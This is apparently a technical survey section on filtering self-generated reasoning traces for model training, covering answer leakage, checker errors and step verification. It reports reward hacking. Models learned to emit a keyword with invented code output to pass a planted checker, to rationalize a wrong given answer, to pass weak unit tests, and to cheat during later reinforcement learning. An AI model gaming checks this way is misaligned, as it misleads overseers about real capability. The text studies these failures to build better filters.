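A team can estimate β directly by giving the model a wrong answer. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) describes a test that replaces the correct answer in the prompt with a random wrong one and counts how often the model's trace ends at that wrong answer. A model that relied on the shown answer did this about four to five times as often as one steered with a learned prompt instead. In one case, the correct option was C but the prompt gave A, and the model argued that A was correct and ruled out the other options.

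### Where showing the answer cost less

Lee and colleagues found that showing the answer did not hurt performance on multiple-choice questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the answer-blind student scored 37.6% and the answer-shown student 40.2%. On MMLU, they scored 54.8% and 54.0%. The researchers' explanation is that choosing an option requires little derivation.

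However, both students had trained on mathematical traces, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of training on answer-shown traces for multiple-choice questions. It may also have given the models little opportunity to reason. The original Qwen3-8B scored 41.9% on GPQA-Diamond in this experiment but 58.1% when Peng and colleagues tested it.

Showing the answer also lowered the score less when Lee and colleagues did so only for problems the model had failed, as STaR does. Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% after training only on solutions it wrote without seeing the answer, and 91.2% after training on those plus the solutions it wrote with the answer shown. The latter made up 45.8% of the second set. The loss of 4.0 points is smaller than the 7.4 expected if the main effect scaled with that share, possibly because the additional problems taught the model something.

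A weaker starting model can improve when trained on answer-shown traces but still do worse than if it had been trained on answer-blind ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose from 79.6% to 82.4% with answer-shown training and to 89.7% with answer-blind training. This is probably why rationalization looked harmless in 2022. GPT-J had few reasoning skills to lose, and its hinted traces covered problems it had not otherwise solved.

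### Cases where answers or hints helped

Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, used reference solutions without showing them to the model that wrote the traces. A 30-billion-parameter reasoning model attempted olympiad and AIME problems while a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted as a tutor. When the tutor rejected a solution, the system cut the trace back to its last useful paragraph and inserted a hint about the next missing step. The first hint only named a goal. If the model stayed stuck, later hints were more specific, and the most specific carried out one step. The tutor rewrote each hint in the model's own style, and the model continued.

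The method produced accepted solutions to 2,130 of 2,500 problems, and 1,362 of these solutions contained hints. Mahdavi and colleagues removed the 121 traces with the clearest defects and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the rest. It scored 64.4% on AIME, compared with 60.6% for the same model trained on unedited traces. Its average proof score rose from 0.97 to 1.15 out of 7, still very low. Training on only the 768 solutions that had needed no hint gave 59.9% on AIME. This result does not show whether hints work better than more sampling, because the unaided set came from one attempt per problem and more attempts would probably have solved others.

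Most of the traces in this study came from a model that was not shown the answer. The student was an instruction-tuned model, trained to follow requests but not to reason at length. This matters because of a result in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to match the word-by-word predictions of a copy that had been given the solution.

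All five reasoning models they trained this way on general mathematics got worse on competition problems, by up to 17% of their original score. The models also wrote fewer phrases that signal doubt or a change of approach, such as "wait". Showing the copy only the final answer did less harm than showing it the full solution. On a simpler arithmetic game, two instruction-tuned models improved by about half a point each. Mahdavi and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell whether their own gain depended on the type of student or on withholding the solution from the model that wrote the traces.

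*Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter model 18,388 patient cases with the correct diagnoses, had it explain each one, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the explanations. The explanations often contained a phrase such as "the ground truth is" followed by the disease. The smaller model used such phrases in 33.9% of its test cases, although it had not been given the diagnosis, and named the wrong disease in 89.1% of those cases. Deleting the phrases from the training traces raised its accuracy from 17.2% to 19.6%. The larger model scored 15.5% when it was not shown the diagnosis.

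This result supports filtering but gives little evidence on whether to show the answer, because the researchers did not train a student on answer-blind traces. They had a reason to show the diagnosis. Without seeing it, a model that is right 15.5% of the time would have produced only about 2,850 correct traces from one attempt per case. Even the filtered student did much worse than a simple search for the most similar training case, which found the right disease 39.4% of the time.

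Without a comparison in which the answer is hidden, it is easy to credit the answer with gains that came from something else. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports an experiment like that of Kaur and colleagues, in which a copy of the model that reasoned at length guided a copy that answered without extended reasoning. In four of six comparisons, the guided copy improved more when its guide had seen only the problem than when the guide had also seen the solution.

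These studies can be consistent with the large loss Lee and colleagues found. Showing the answer is most harmful when a capable reasoning model writes reasoning to reach it and then trains on the result. It can help when the student has little reasoning ability to lose, when the model writing the trace receives only a hint about the next step, or when there would otherwise be almost no data. No experiment varied all of these conditions together, so a team should test the effect on its own model.

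### A procedure

1. Generate answer-blind, and sample more on the problems that fail. Leave a problem out if it still has no correct solution. Solutions that turn up only once in many attempts need a check of their reasoning, since many of them will be lucky.

2. If too few problems remain, screen the generator before showing it any answers at scale. Run about 500 problems through the answer-blind prompt and the intended answer-shown prompt, and compare the answer-first rates. Leave out problems whose answer already appears in the question. Across the eight models that Lee and colleagues tested, each additional point in the answer-first rate went with about one more point lost on MATH-500. With 500 problems, the difference has a margin of error of about six points, so a rise of 20 points is a clear warning and a rise of 5 may be noise.

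3. Repeat the screen with wrong answers in about a hundred of the prompts, and count how many traces arrive at them. This catches a model that follows the given answer without stating it early, which the answer-first rate would miss.

4. Don't ask for reasoning that reaches the answer. Start with the final-check or out-of-band prompt, whose exact wording Lee and colleagues released with their code, and use derive-first as a fallback. If the model can't solve the problem under any of these, have a second model that holds the reference solution give a hint about the next step.

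5. Drop the traces that state the answer in the first 20% of their reasoning, and delete any sentence that refers to a given answer. This is only a partial repair, because the traces that stated the answer late still cost 8.6 points.

6. Label every answer-shown solution in the training set, and train a second model without them. Keep them only if they improve accuracy on hard problems that neither model trained on.

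## Final-answer checks that guesses and shortcuts can pass

Hiding the answer from the model stops it from copying the answer, but a flawed trace can still pass the check. It may end in the correct answer by luck, or the checker may accept a wrong one. Let g be the chance that a flawed trace ends in the correct answer, ρ₀ the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer (a false acceptance), and ρ₁ the chance that it rejects a correct one (a false rejection). If the checker's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, then

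β = g(1 − ρ₁) + (1 − g)ρ₀.

Replacing g in the same formula with the chance that a sound trace ends in the correct answer gives α. The answer format largely determines g, and the checker determines ρ₀ and ρ₁.

### Answer formats and lucky guesses

The table assumes an error-free checker, α = 0.95 and a model that guesses blindly whenever its reasoning fails.

| Answer format | g | Flawed share if p = 0.3 | Flawed share if p = 0.05 |
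|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.5 | 55% | 91% |
| Four options | 0.25 | 38% | 83% |
| Five options | 0.2 | 33% | 80% |
| Ten options | 0.1 | 20% | 67% |
| Whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 2% |

A blind guess at an open expression, such as a formula or a function, is almost never right. But models can often make an informed guess or recall a memorized answer, so the last row understates the flawed share. If g is 0.05 for a whole-number answer, that share rises to 11% at p = 0.3 and 50% at p = 0.05.

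Zelikman and colleagues listed easy guessing as a limitation of STaR and left open the problem of filtering out bad reasoning on tasks where answers are easy to guess. In some of their CommonsenseQA traces, the model reached the right option with hardly any argument. It wrote that the answer must have some property mentioned in the question, stated that one option had it, and chose that option without explaining why.

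Sampling many solutions per problem makes it more likely that at least one guess will pass. Suppose a model can't reason about a problem at all and guesses at random. With 32 samples and five answer options, about six solutions will pass on average, and the chance that at least one passes is 99.9%. If the answer is instead a whole number from 0 to 999, that chance is 3%. On multiple-choice data, then, the number of problems with at least one accepted solution is almost useless for estimating how many the model can solve.

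### Wrong answers that the checker accepts

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of checker errors in reinforcement learning. They found that whether a checker mostly accepts wrong answers or mostly rejects right ones depends on what it tests and who built it.

When programs compare a final answer with a reference, most of their errors are false rejections. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. When ρ₀ = 0, false rejections waste samples but don't raise the share of accepted solutions that are flawed, because they lower α and β by the same factor. Some wrong answers do get through. One configuration accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, as a tolerance of one part in 10,000 would. Miscounting by one is common in counting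 problems, so that tolerance accepts solutions that make this mistake. A wrong reference answer is worse, since the checker then rejects sound solutions and accepts only flawed ones that reach the same wrong answer.

Unit tests tend to accept some wrong programs because they cover only a few inputs. If the task is to return the largest number in a list and the tests are [1, 2, 3] and [5], a program that returns the last number passes both. Gupta and Joshi report that an 80-fold expansion of the tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, lowered measured pass rates by up to 28.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, where models repair bugs in real software projects, a deliberate search found repairs that were known to be incorrect but passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Ordinary samples would wrongly pass less often than the results of a deliberate search, but a pipeline that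 draws dozens of samples per task and keeps whatever passes is also a kind of search.

Language models that judge answers also tend to accept too many wrong ones. On MATH-500, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Some judges also pass responses because of superficial features unrelated to the answer, and larger judges aren't reliably safer. Other judges are stricter, including a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

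The next table applies these rates to the earlier hard problem, where 5% of traces are sound. A sound trace ends in the correct answer 95% of the time, and a flawed one does so 5% of the time. J is the chance that the checker accepts a correct answer minus the chance that it accepts a wrong one, which equals 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁.

| Checker | ρ₀ | ρ₁ | J | Accepted traces that are flawed | Accepted answers that are wrong |
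|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0% | 0% | 1 | 50% | 0% |
| Rule-based, MATH-500 rates | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 50% | 0% |
| Lenient (invented rates) | 10% | 0% | 0.90 | 74% | 49% |
| Model judge, MATH-500 rates | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 89% | 79% |

The rule-based and lenient checkers have almost the same J, yet about half of what the lenient one accepts is wrong.

### Random errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish random from systematic checker errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. It is systematic if its probability also depends on something else in the problem or the solution, such as a keyword or an answer close to the reference. A model can learn to exploit systematic errors, for example by producing the keyword, but not random ones.

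In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out what random errors do under GRPO. A correct answer earns a reward with probability 1 − ρ₁ and a wrong one with probability ρ₀, so their average rewards differ by J. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, σ, which makes the average advantage of a correct answer J/σ larger than that of a wrong one. If w is the model's chance of answering a problem wrongly and η is the learning rate, then

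dw/dt = −η · (J/σ) · w²(1 − w)².

If J is positive, meaning that the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, w falls toward zero. If J is zero the model only drifts, and if J is negative it gets worse. Rad and colleagues conclude that when J is positive, random errors change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, and that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. They added random errors to the rewards while training Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python code, and found that the direction of learning changed at J = 0.

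However, slower training can still mean a lower score when its length is fixed. According to Gupta and Joshi, the clean run in that experiment scored 20.8, while runs at J = 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. Random errors also slow the final part of training more than one would expect from J. With a perfect checker, w eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², but with any false rejections it shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Ten times as much training then removes 90% of the remaining errors instead of 99%.

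Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.9% on MATH-500 without noise and 72.0% when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, where J is still 0.4.

A positive J also gives less protection when the checker's errors depend on the solution. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a checker accept 20% of wrong answers and reject either 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on their format. J was never below 0.35, but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on six benchmarks fell from 20.3% to 17.6%.

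### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, tested the effect of systematic checker errors on decimal sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The models wrote 256 solutions per step, four to each problem. The researchers planted one kind of error at a time in the checker and used the exact result only to measure true accuracy. The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems.

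| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

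When the checker accepted near misses, its false acceptance rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every solution then earned a reward, the advantages within each group shrank to nearly zero, and accuracy stopped rising. Training raised OLMo3-7B's accuracy on a single attempt, but its pass@16, the share of problems with at least one correct solution in 16 attempts, fell from 75.8% before training to 70.4%. This drop matters to a pipeline that depends on sampling many solutions.

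The two keywords led to different results because the models answered differently with each one. With "Certainly", they began with the word and mostly reasoned correctly, so true accuracy rose for a while and then stalled. With "python", they wrote something that looked like code and made up its output. The checker rewarded the made-up results as much as correct ones, and the models lost the ability to add.

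To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues defined a phrase's *conditional advantage* as the average advantage, under the exact checker, of the solutions that contain it. A positive value means solutions with the phrase are right more often than other attempts at the same problem. They trained about 60 models, each with a checker that accepted a different three-word phrase. Four of these models illustrate the pattern.

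| Phrase that the checker accepts | Solutions containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

A phrase's starting frequency roughly sets the checker's initial false acceptance rate. "To the result" and "reason step by" started at about the same rate, but the "to the result" run reached 68%, while the "reason step by" run fell to 2%, with the model repeating its instructions instead of solving the problem. "Let me verify" had nearly the same conditional advantage as "reason step by" but was rarer, and the model stopped using it. Each phrase had only one run, and some runs ended early, so individual results are less reliable than the overall pattern.

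Initial rates were also misleading for checks that tolerated near misses on only one side of the correct answer. These checks accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than checks that tolerated near misses on both sides, but they led to worse results, especially for OLMo3-7B, probably because the rewards pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

These results held over three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model, but the planted errors were unusually easy to trigger. An instruction-tuned model that never wrote "python" was unaffected by the error involving that word. Gupta and Joshi found both outcomes with real checkers. With one model as the judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly to empty responses. Weak tests for MBPP, a set of short Python problems, raised the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on held-out tests almost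 unchanged. False acceptances did not grow over 800 steps.

### How far this applies to filtered fine-tuning

Egashira et al. and Rad et al. studied online training, which makes rejected solutions less likely and in which the same checker scores the model's solutions hundreds of times. A filter only selects solutions for the model to imitate, usually over one or a few rounds. As in online training, a single round of filtering raises the share of correct answers only if J is positive, but the size of the improvement is different. Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by ρ₀/(1 − ρ₁), so a small false acceptance rate (ρ₀) matters much more than an equally small false rejection rate (ρ₁). A pipeline with only a few rounds also can't rely on further training to make up for slower learning.

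Systematic errors in the checker should also carry over into the trained model. Suppose 12.8% of solutions contain a phrase that the checker always accepts, and 20% of the others are correct and pass. After filtering, 42% of the training set contains the phrase. A model that copies the training set would use the phrase about three times as often after one round. If the checker tolerates near misses so loosely that almost every solution passes, improvement should also stall, because training on everything the model writes barely changes what it writes. The effect of further rounds depends on how the model's outputs change in each round.

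None of these researchers planted a systematic error in the checker of a filtered fine-tuning pipeline, so the size of the effect there is unknown. It is also unclear whether collapse would occur without training that makes rejected solutions less likely. One result suggests that a small share of cheating solutions in the training data can matter if reinforcement learning comes later. Gupta and Joshi describe six models trained on worked solutions, 1.2% of which exploited the checker. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six models began cheating within 100 steps and their true scores collapsed. Misra and colleagues found that reinforcement learning repaired the damage from corrupted solutions, but their checker could not be cheated in this way.

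### Choosing and repairing the check

Converting multiple-choice questions to open answers is the easiest improvement. For most calculations, this only requires deleting the options. A yes-or-no question can often be changed to ask for something hard to guess, such as a number's largest prime factor instead of whether the number is prime. The answer checker then has to recognize more forms of the same answer. Four configurations of common mathematical checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers rewritten in an equivalent form, so a team should test its own checker on such rewrites.

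Questions of the form "which of the following is true" are hard to convert to open-ended form. For these, the acceptance rate m gives a rough estimate of how many accepted solutions are sound. If p is the fraction of all solutions that are sound, and α and β are the probabilities of accepting a sound and an unsound solution, then m = pα + (1 − p)β, so p = (m − β)/(α − β). With five options, β = 0.2 and α = 0.95, a problem with 24% of its solutions accepted has p ≈ 0.05, and only about 21% of its accepted solutions are sound. At 60% accepted, about 84% are. With 32 samples, the margin of error on m is about 14 percentage points near chance, so dropping problems with fewer than 40% accepted is sensible. The drawback is that this also removes the hardest problems.

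Running accepted programs on held-out tests catches solutions that fit only the visible ones. Gupta and Joshi report that checking 16 sampled programs per task was enough to predict where weak tests would reward wrong code, and that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the problem. Model-written tests also need to be checked, first by confirming that the reference solution passes them. In one set of model-written repairs, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

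An average error rate can hide the errors that a model is likely to learn. Suppose a team rechecks 400 accepted solutions more strictly and finds 20 wrong ones, a rate of 5%. If 16 of them share an opening that appears in only 40 solutions, the error rate is 40% with that opening and about 1% without it. The team should compare accepted errors by opening words, length, answer format and distance from the reference, and then track the suspicious features from round to round. A feature that is already common and goes with wrong answers is more urgent to fix. Using an exact checker occasionally also helps. In the ETH Zurich experiment, using one every tenth step mostly repaired the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required one every second step.

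A team that knows its checker's random error rates can correct the rewards. Cai and colleagues describe two ways. The *backward correction* replaces the observed reward R, which is 1 or 0, with

(R − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

If a checker accepts wrong answers at rate ρ₀ = 0.1 and rejects correct ones at rate ρ₁ = 0.2, the corrected reward is 1.29 for an accepted solution and −0.14 for a rejected one. Correct answers then average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 1 and wrong ones average 0, as they would with a perfect checker. But the correction requires knowing both error rates, and it makes training unstable when J = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁ is small, because it divides by J.

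The *forward correction* needs only the false rejection rate. It gives accepted solutions a weight of ρ₁ and rejected ones a weight of ρ₁ − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. These weights average zero for correct answers and −J for wrong ones, so the update makes wrong answers less likely, which on average has the same effect as making correct ones more likely. Both corrections have to come after GRPO's group normalization, because subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any earlier rescaling of the rewards.

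Cai and colleagues estimated ρ₁ during training by having a small language model recheck a random sample of the answers that the rule-based checker rejected. With the forward correction, four models scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher on average than with the rule alone. Using the small model only to overturn rejections, without the correction, lowered the average for three of the four. The correction assumes that errors are random, and Gupta and Joshi report that it failed when the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes. Neither correction has been tested against errors that a model can learn to trigger.

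With a plain outcome filter, these corrections only change the learning rate, because every accepted solution gets the same corrected reward and the filter discards the rejected solutions that would have received negative weights. Such a pipeline has to remove false acceptances or give less weight to problems where the estimated share of sound solutions is low.

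## Checking steps by recomputation and formal proof

A filter has to check a solution's steps to remove those that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, but this doesn't always require a trained judge. A program can recompute the arithmetic or run the solution's method on different numbers, and a proof assistant can test whether one step follows from another. However, each check covers only part of a derivation, and the flaw is often in another part.

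### Recomputing the arithmetic

Yuan and colleagues already discarded solutions whose arithmetic failed a Python check. Zhang (2026), in *Stabilizing Iterative Self-Training with Verified Reasoning via Symbolic Recursive Self-Alignment*, added further tests in a filter now called Verified Self-Improvement (VSI). A solution enters the training set only if it passes four checks:

1. **Answer.** The final number matches the reference.
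2. **Arithmetic.** A program finds expressions of the form "A × B = C", with any of the four basic operations, and recomputes them with SymPy, a computer-algebra library. At least 80% must be correct to within a millionth.
3. **Named quantities.** The program records lines such as "total = 100" or "there are 12 apples". It rejects the solution if a name reappears more than two steps later with a value that differs by more than 50%.
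4. **Domain constraints.** Counts can't be negative, people and objects come in whole numbers, and parts must add up to the whole where the program can detect this.

Zhang's example of a bad step is 9 × 5 = 50. The arithmetic check catches this error only in solutions with few expressions. A solution with this error and three correct expressions scores 75% and fails, but one with four correct expressions scores exactly 80% and passes. Solutions contain about three to five expressions on average, so many are close to the cutoff.

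A solution passes the arithmetic check automatically if the program can't read any expression in it, so an error written in words, such as "nine times five is fifty", would pass. In the first round, the parser found expressions in 78.3% of correct-answer solutions, so about 22% passed without any arithmetic being checked. The pipeline also lowers the threshold from 80% to 50% whenever fewer than 500 solutions pass all four checks.

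Sound solutions can fail these checks. The line 10 ÷ 3 = 3.33 is off by more than a millionth, so it counts as wrong. A solution that uses "total" first for apples and later for the whole shopping bill can fail the third check. An average of 2.5 children per family might fail the fourth. Reasoning models also make mistakes and correct them, and Hegde (2026) warns in *Detection Is Not Enough* that a similar parser can't distinguish a retracted equation from one the model still relies on.

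Recomputation has a larger gap, because a wrong plan can consist entirely of true equations. Hegde had LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an older 7-billion-parameter model, solve GSM8K problems and found no false equation in 67.1% of its wrong solutions. In one problem, a farmer's ducks lay 16 eggs. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each, so she earns $18. The model wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. Hegde's detector, which combined the validity of the equations with other signs of internal consistency, flagged 12% of solutions with a wrong plan and 18.3% of correct ones.

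Those solutions had wrong answers, but recomputation has the same weakness when flawed reasoning gives a correct answer. For example, 16/64 does equal 1/4, so recomputation accepts the step even if a student got there by cancelling the 6s.

### Results over five rounds

Zhang trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, on the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote eight solutions per problem, and Zhang fine-tuned it on the solutions that passed the filter. In the first round, about 78% of the 59,784 solutions had the correct answer and 52% passed all four checks, so the checks rejected 34% of the solutions with correct answers. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K's test questions.

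| Filter | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 82.1% | 81.2% | 78.1% | 75.4% | 73.2% |
| Answer only | 80.5% | 84.8% | 86.2% | 86.6% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| All four checks | 80.5% | 84.2% | 86.7% | 88.2% | 89.5% | 91.0% |

Keeping each problem's most common answer gave a final accuracy of 85.1%, close to the outcome filter. On MATH-500, which the models had not trained on, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 51.2% with all four checks and to 46.2% with the outcome filter. Zhang also tried direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one solution over another. The preferred solution passed all the checks, and the other had the correct answer but failed a check. This reached 91.2% on GSM8K, a gain of 0.2 points, but repeated evaluations of the same model differed by one to two points.

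The final 5.2-point gap between the two filters is about four standard errors on 1,319 test questions, so the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain it. It is less clear whether the gap comes from removing flawed reasoning.

### What the checks rejected

VSI's rejection rate of 34% looks too high for grade-school problems. Human labellers for Mang and colleagues found flaws in 14% of correct-answer solutions to MATH problems, which are harder. The comparison is rough because those solutions came from other versions of Qwen3-4B. But if at most 14% of the correct-answer solutions on GSM8K were flawed, more than half of the solutions VSI rejected were sound.

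Zhang examined 100 rejected solutions by hand and estimates false rejections at 1.8% to 3.5%, much lower than this comparison suggests. The estimate comes from an analysis of the equation parser, which rejected 9.1% to 21.2% of solutions, so it may not cover the other checks. If both ranges are percentages of the same set of solutions, about one in five or six of the parser's rejections was a mistake.

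The individual pass rates also raise doubts about the checks. Among correct-answer solutions in round 1, 84.1% passed the arithmetic check, 87.2% the check on named quantities and 91.8% the constraint check. If failures on the three checks were independent, 67.3% of solutions would pass all of them, and 66.3% did. Bad solutions would probably fail several checks at once, making the combined pass rate higher than 67.3%. Failures could be independent because each check mostly reacts to quirks of wording, although different kinds of real error could also be unrelated.

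Zhang reports that, among solutions with correct answers, the share passing the checks rose over the rounds under VSI but not under the outcome filter. The rise is weak evidence of better reasoning, because the model had trained on solutions selected by those same checks and may have learned to write solutions that suit the parser.

### Cleaner reasoning or finished solutions

Zhang cut off solutions at 1,536 tokens when sampling and at 2,048 when testing, which is short for a reasoning model. Any solution that hadn't reached its answer by then counted as wrong. The baseline of 45.5% on MATH-500 suggests this happened often. In *ThinkBit* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B, which is less than half the size of Zhang's model, scored 90.2% on MATH-500 with up to 32,000 tokens. It scored 77.0% even when the researchers stopped its reasoning after about 2,000 tokens and made it answer.

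Short token limits also lower scores on GSM8K. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B scored 79.2% with 1,024 tokens, 90.4% with 2,048 and 91.5% with 4,096. Even at 4,096 tokens, 15% of its answers were cut off. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), the same model, limited to 512 tokens, scored 60.0% on 120 questions when it reasoned at length first and 98.3% when it didn't. In *SwiReasoning* (2025), Qwen3-8B scored 95.4% with one decoding method when its solutions averaged about 2,070 tokens, and 80.1% when a smaller budget reduced the average to about 1,530.

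A model that only learned to finish sooner could therefore gain many points on Zhang's test. Both the outcome filter and VSI favor shorter solutions, because a solution must finish within 1,536 tokens to count as correct. VSI may favor them more strongly, since a long trace has more chances to contain a retracted sum or a reused name. The fall to 73.2% without a filter may have a similar cause, because that training set probably included unfinished solutions.

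Training under a token limit can make a model less accurate when the limit is lifted. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), reinforcement learning with a limit of about 4,000 tokens raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 7.8% to 44.3% at one of the tighter test budgets, but lowered it from 78.3% to 48.2% at the largest. Zhang's models trained on filtered solutions instead, so the size of the effect may differ, but a test under a short limit wouldn't reveal this loss.

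Four controls would help separate cleaner reasoning from shorter or better-finished solutions:

1. Test every model again with at least 16,000 tokens, and report how many solutions finish and how long they are.
2. At the original limit, make unfinished solutions give an answer. In *Settle* (2026), training Qwen3-4B to stop earlier raised its ordinary accuracy from 93.89% to 94.38%, but its accuracy with forced answers fell from 95.23% to 94.73%. The gain came from finishing in time.
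3. Add the random-selection control described earlier, matched to the VSI set in length as well as number and difficulty. If VSI still does better, shorter training solutions don't explain its advantage.
4. Hand-label a sample of each final model's correct-answer solutions.

If the 5.2-point gap remains after the first three controls and the labellers find fewer flaws in the VSI model's solutions, cleaner training data would be the best explanation. There is no known replication. The filter is still worth trying, since its checks take about ten minutes of processor time per round. But a team should treat it as a heuristic that removes some bad arithmetic, and check a sample of its rejections before trusting them.

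### Solutions that run as programs

When a model writes its solution as a program, the computer does the arithmetic, which removes most calculation errors. But running the program doesn't check whether the model chose the right calculation. *Adversarial Math Word Problem Generation* (2024) found wrong logic or answers in 1% of the programs generated for GSM8K and 2.5% of those for MultiArith, another set of word problems.

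In one MultiArith problem, Paige's team scored 41 points, of which Paige scored 11 and everyone else 6 each. The team has (41 − 11)/6 = 5 other players, so 6 in all, but the data set gives 5 as the answer. GPT-4's program counted Paige and got 6. An outcome filter would reject that program and keep one that left her out of the count.

A program can also reach the right output without solving the problem. It might print a remembered answer, or test a few small cases and assume the pattern continues. Running it with different inputs exposes a remembered answer, because the output doesn't change.

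### Running the method on changed numbers

Hegde applied this idea to ordinary written solutions. A parser turns the trace into a small program by replacing each number with the quantity it came from in the question or an earlier step. For the duck problem, the program is price × (eggs × eaten − eaten − baked). The method then changes one number in the question, runs the program to get the trace's prediction, and asks the model to solve the changed question. With a price of $5 instead of $2, the program predicted $205 and the model answered $450, while the correct answer was $45. The mismatch between the program and the model counts against the trace.

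Hegde could safely change a number in only 71% of the GSM8K test questions, and 847 of those questions also had a first solution with a readable answer. When the prediction matched the model's new answer, the original solution was correct 60.6% of the time, compared with 31.6% overall. A mismatch was much less informative because it occurred for 45.5% of correct solutions as well as 83.6% of wrong ones. These false alarms arose partly because the model solved only about 29% of the changed questions. A stronger model should produce fewer of them, but Hegde did not test one.

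A self-training pipeline can avoid relying on the model's unreliable second answer if it has a trusted program that solves each problem. Hegde tried this on 1,500 training solutions, using the calculations that come with GSM8K to find the true answer to each changed question. Programs extracted from solutions with correct answers got the changed question right 77.9% of the time, compared with 7.2% for solutions with wrong answers. The other 22.1% of solutions with correct answers probably include both flawed methods that happened to reach the right answer and sound methods that the parser misread.

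Under Hegde's rule, a match counts in a solution's favour, but a mismatch never counts against it. A pipeline that caps the number of solutions per problem applies the rule by choosing matching solutions first. Hard problems with few solutions lose none of them, but their flawed solutions also stay in the training set.

Some flawed methods pass the test. In the reflection problem described earlier, where the model undid two moves instead of six, changing the coordinates would not expose the mistake. Changing six to seven would, but Hegde's method only changes numbers that at least one candidate solution uses, and this solution did not use the six. The test is also of little use for proofs, and it would miss a missing check for x = 0 unless the new numbers happen to make x zero.

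Teams that generate new problems this way also need to confirm that the wording still matches the program. *VeRA* (2026) does this partly with an answer judge, which sees the program's answer twice and a slightly altered answer three times, in random order. The problem passes if the judge is right at least four out of five times. On 50 AIME problems, this rule accepted one bad problem and rejected three good ones. A rule requiring five out of five accepted no bad problems but rejected 14 good ones.

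### Translating steps into a formal proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. It can check claims that redoing the arithmetic can't, such as whether a condition is both necessary and sufficient. But a model first has to translate the English into Lean, and Lean verifies only the translated statement.

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, translated each step of a solution into a formal statement to prove. If a step rewrites an inequality, for example, the old inequality becomes the assumption and the new one the claim to prove. GPT-4o wrote the translations, and a separate model tried up to 16 proofs of each. About 72.2% of steps had a usable translation, 80.9% of those translations were faithful to the step, and the prover succeeded on 81.2% of 30,809 translated statements. Multiplying the three rates suggests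 that about 47% of steps end with a proof of the right claim. At that rate, if a solution has five steps that all need proof, the chance of proving all five is about 2%.

A failed proof is therefore weak evidence that a step is wrong. Liu and colleagues trained a small neural network to score each solution from its pattern of proved, unproved and untranslatable steps, rather than rejecting solutions for failed proofs. However, the network was trained on whether final answers were correct, so it may be little help in a pipeline that has already removed the wrong answers. The prover was weaker on geometry, where it proved 72.3% of statements. It needed about seven attempts per step, or roughly 1.7 million attempts for 30,000 solutions of eight steps each.

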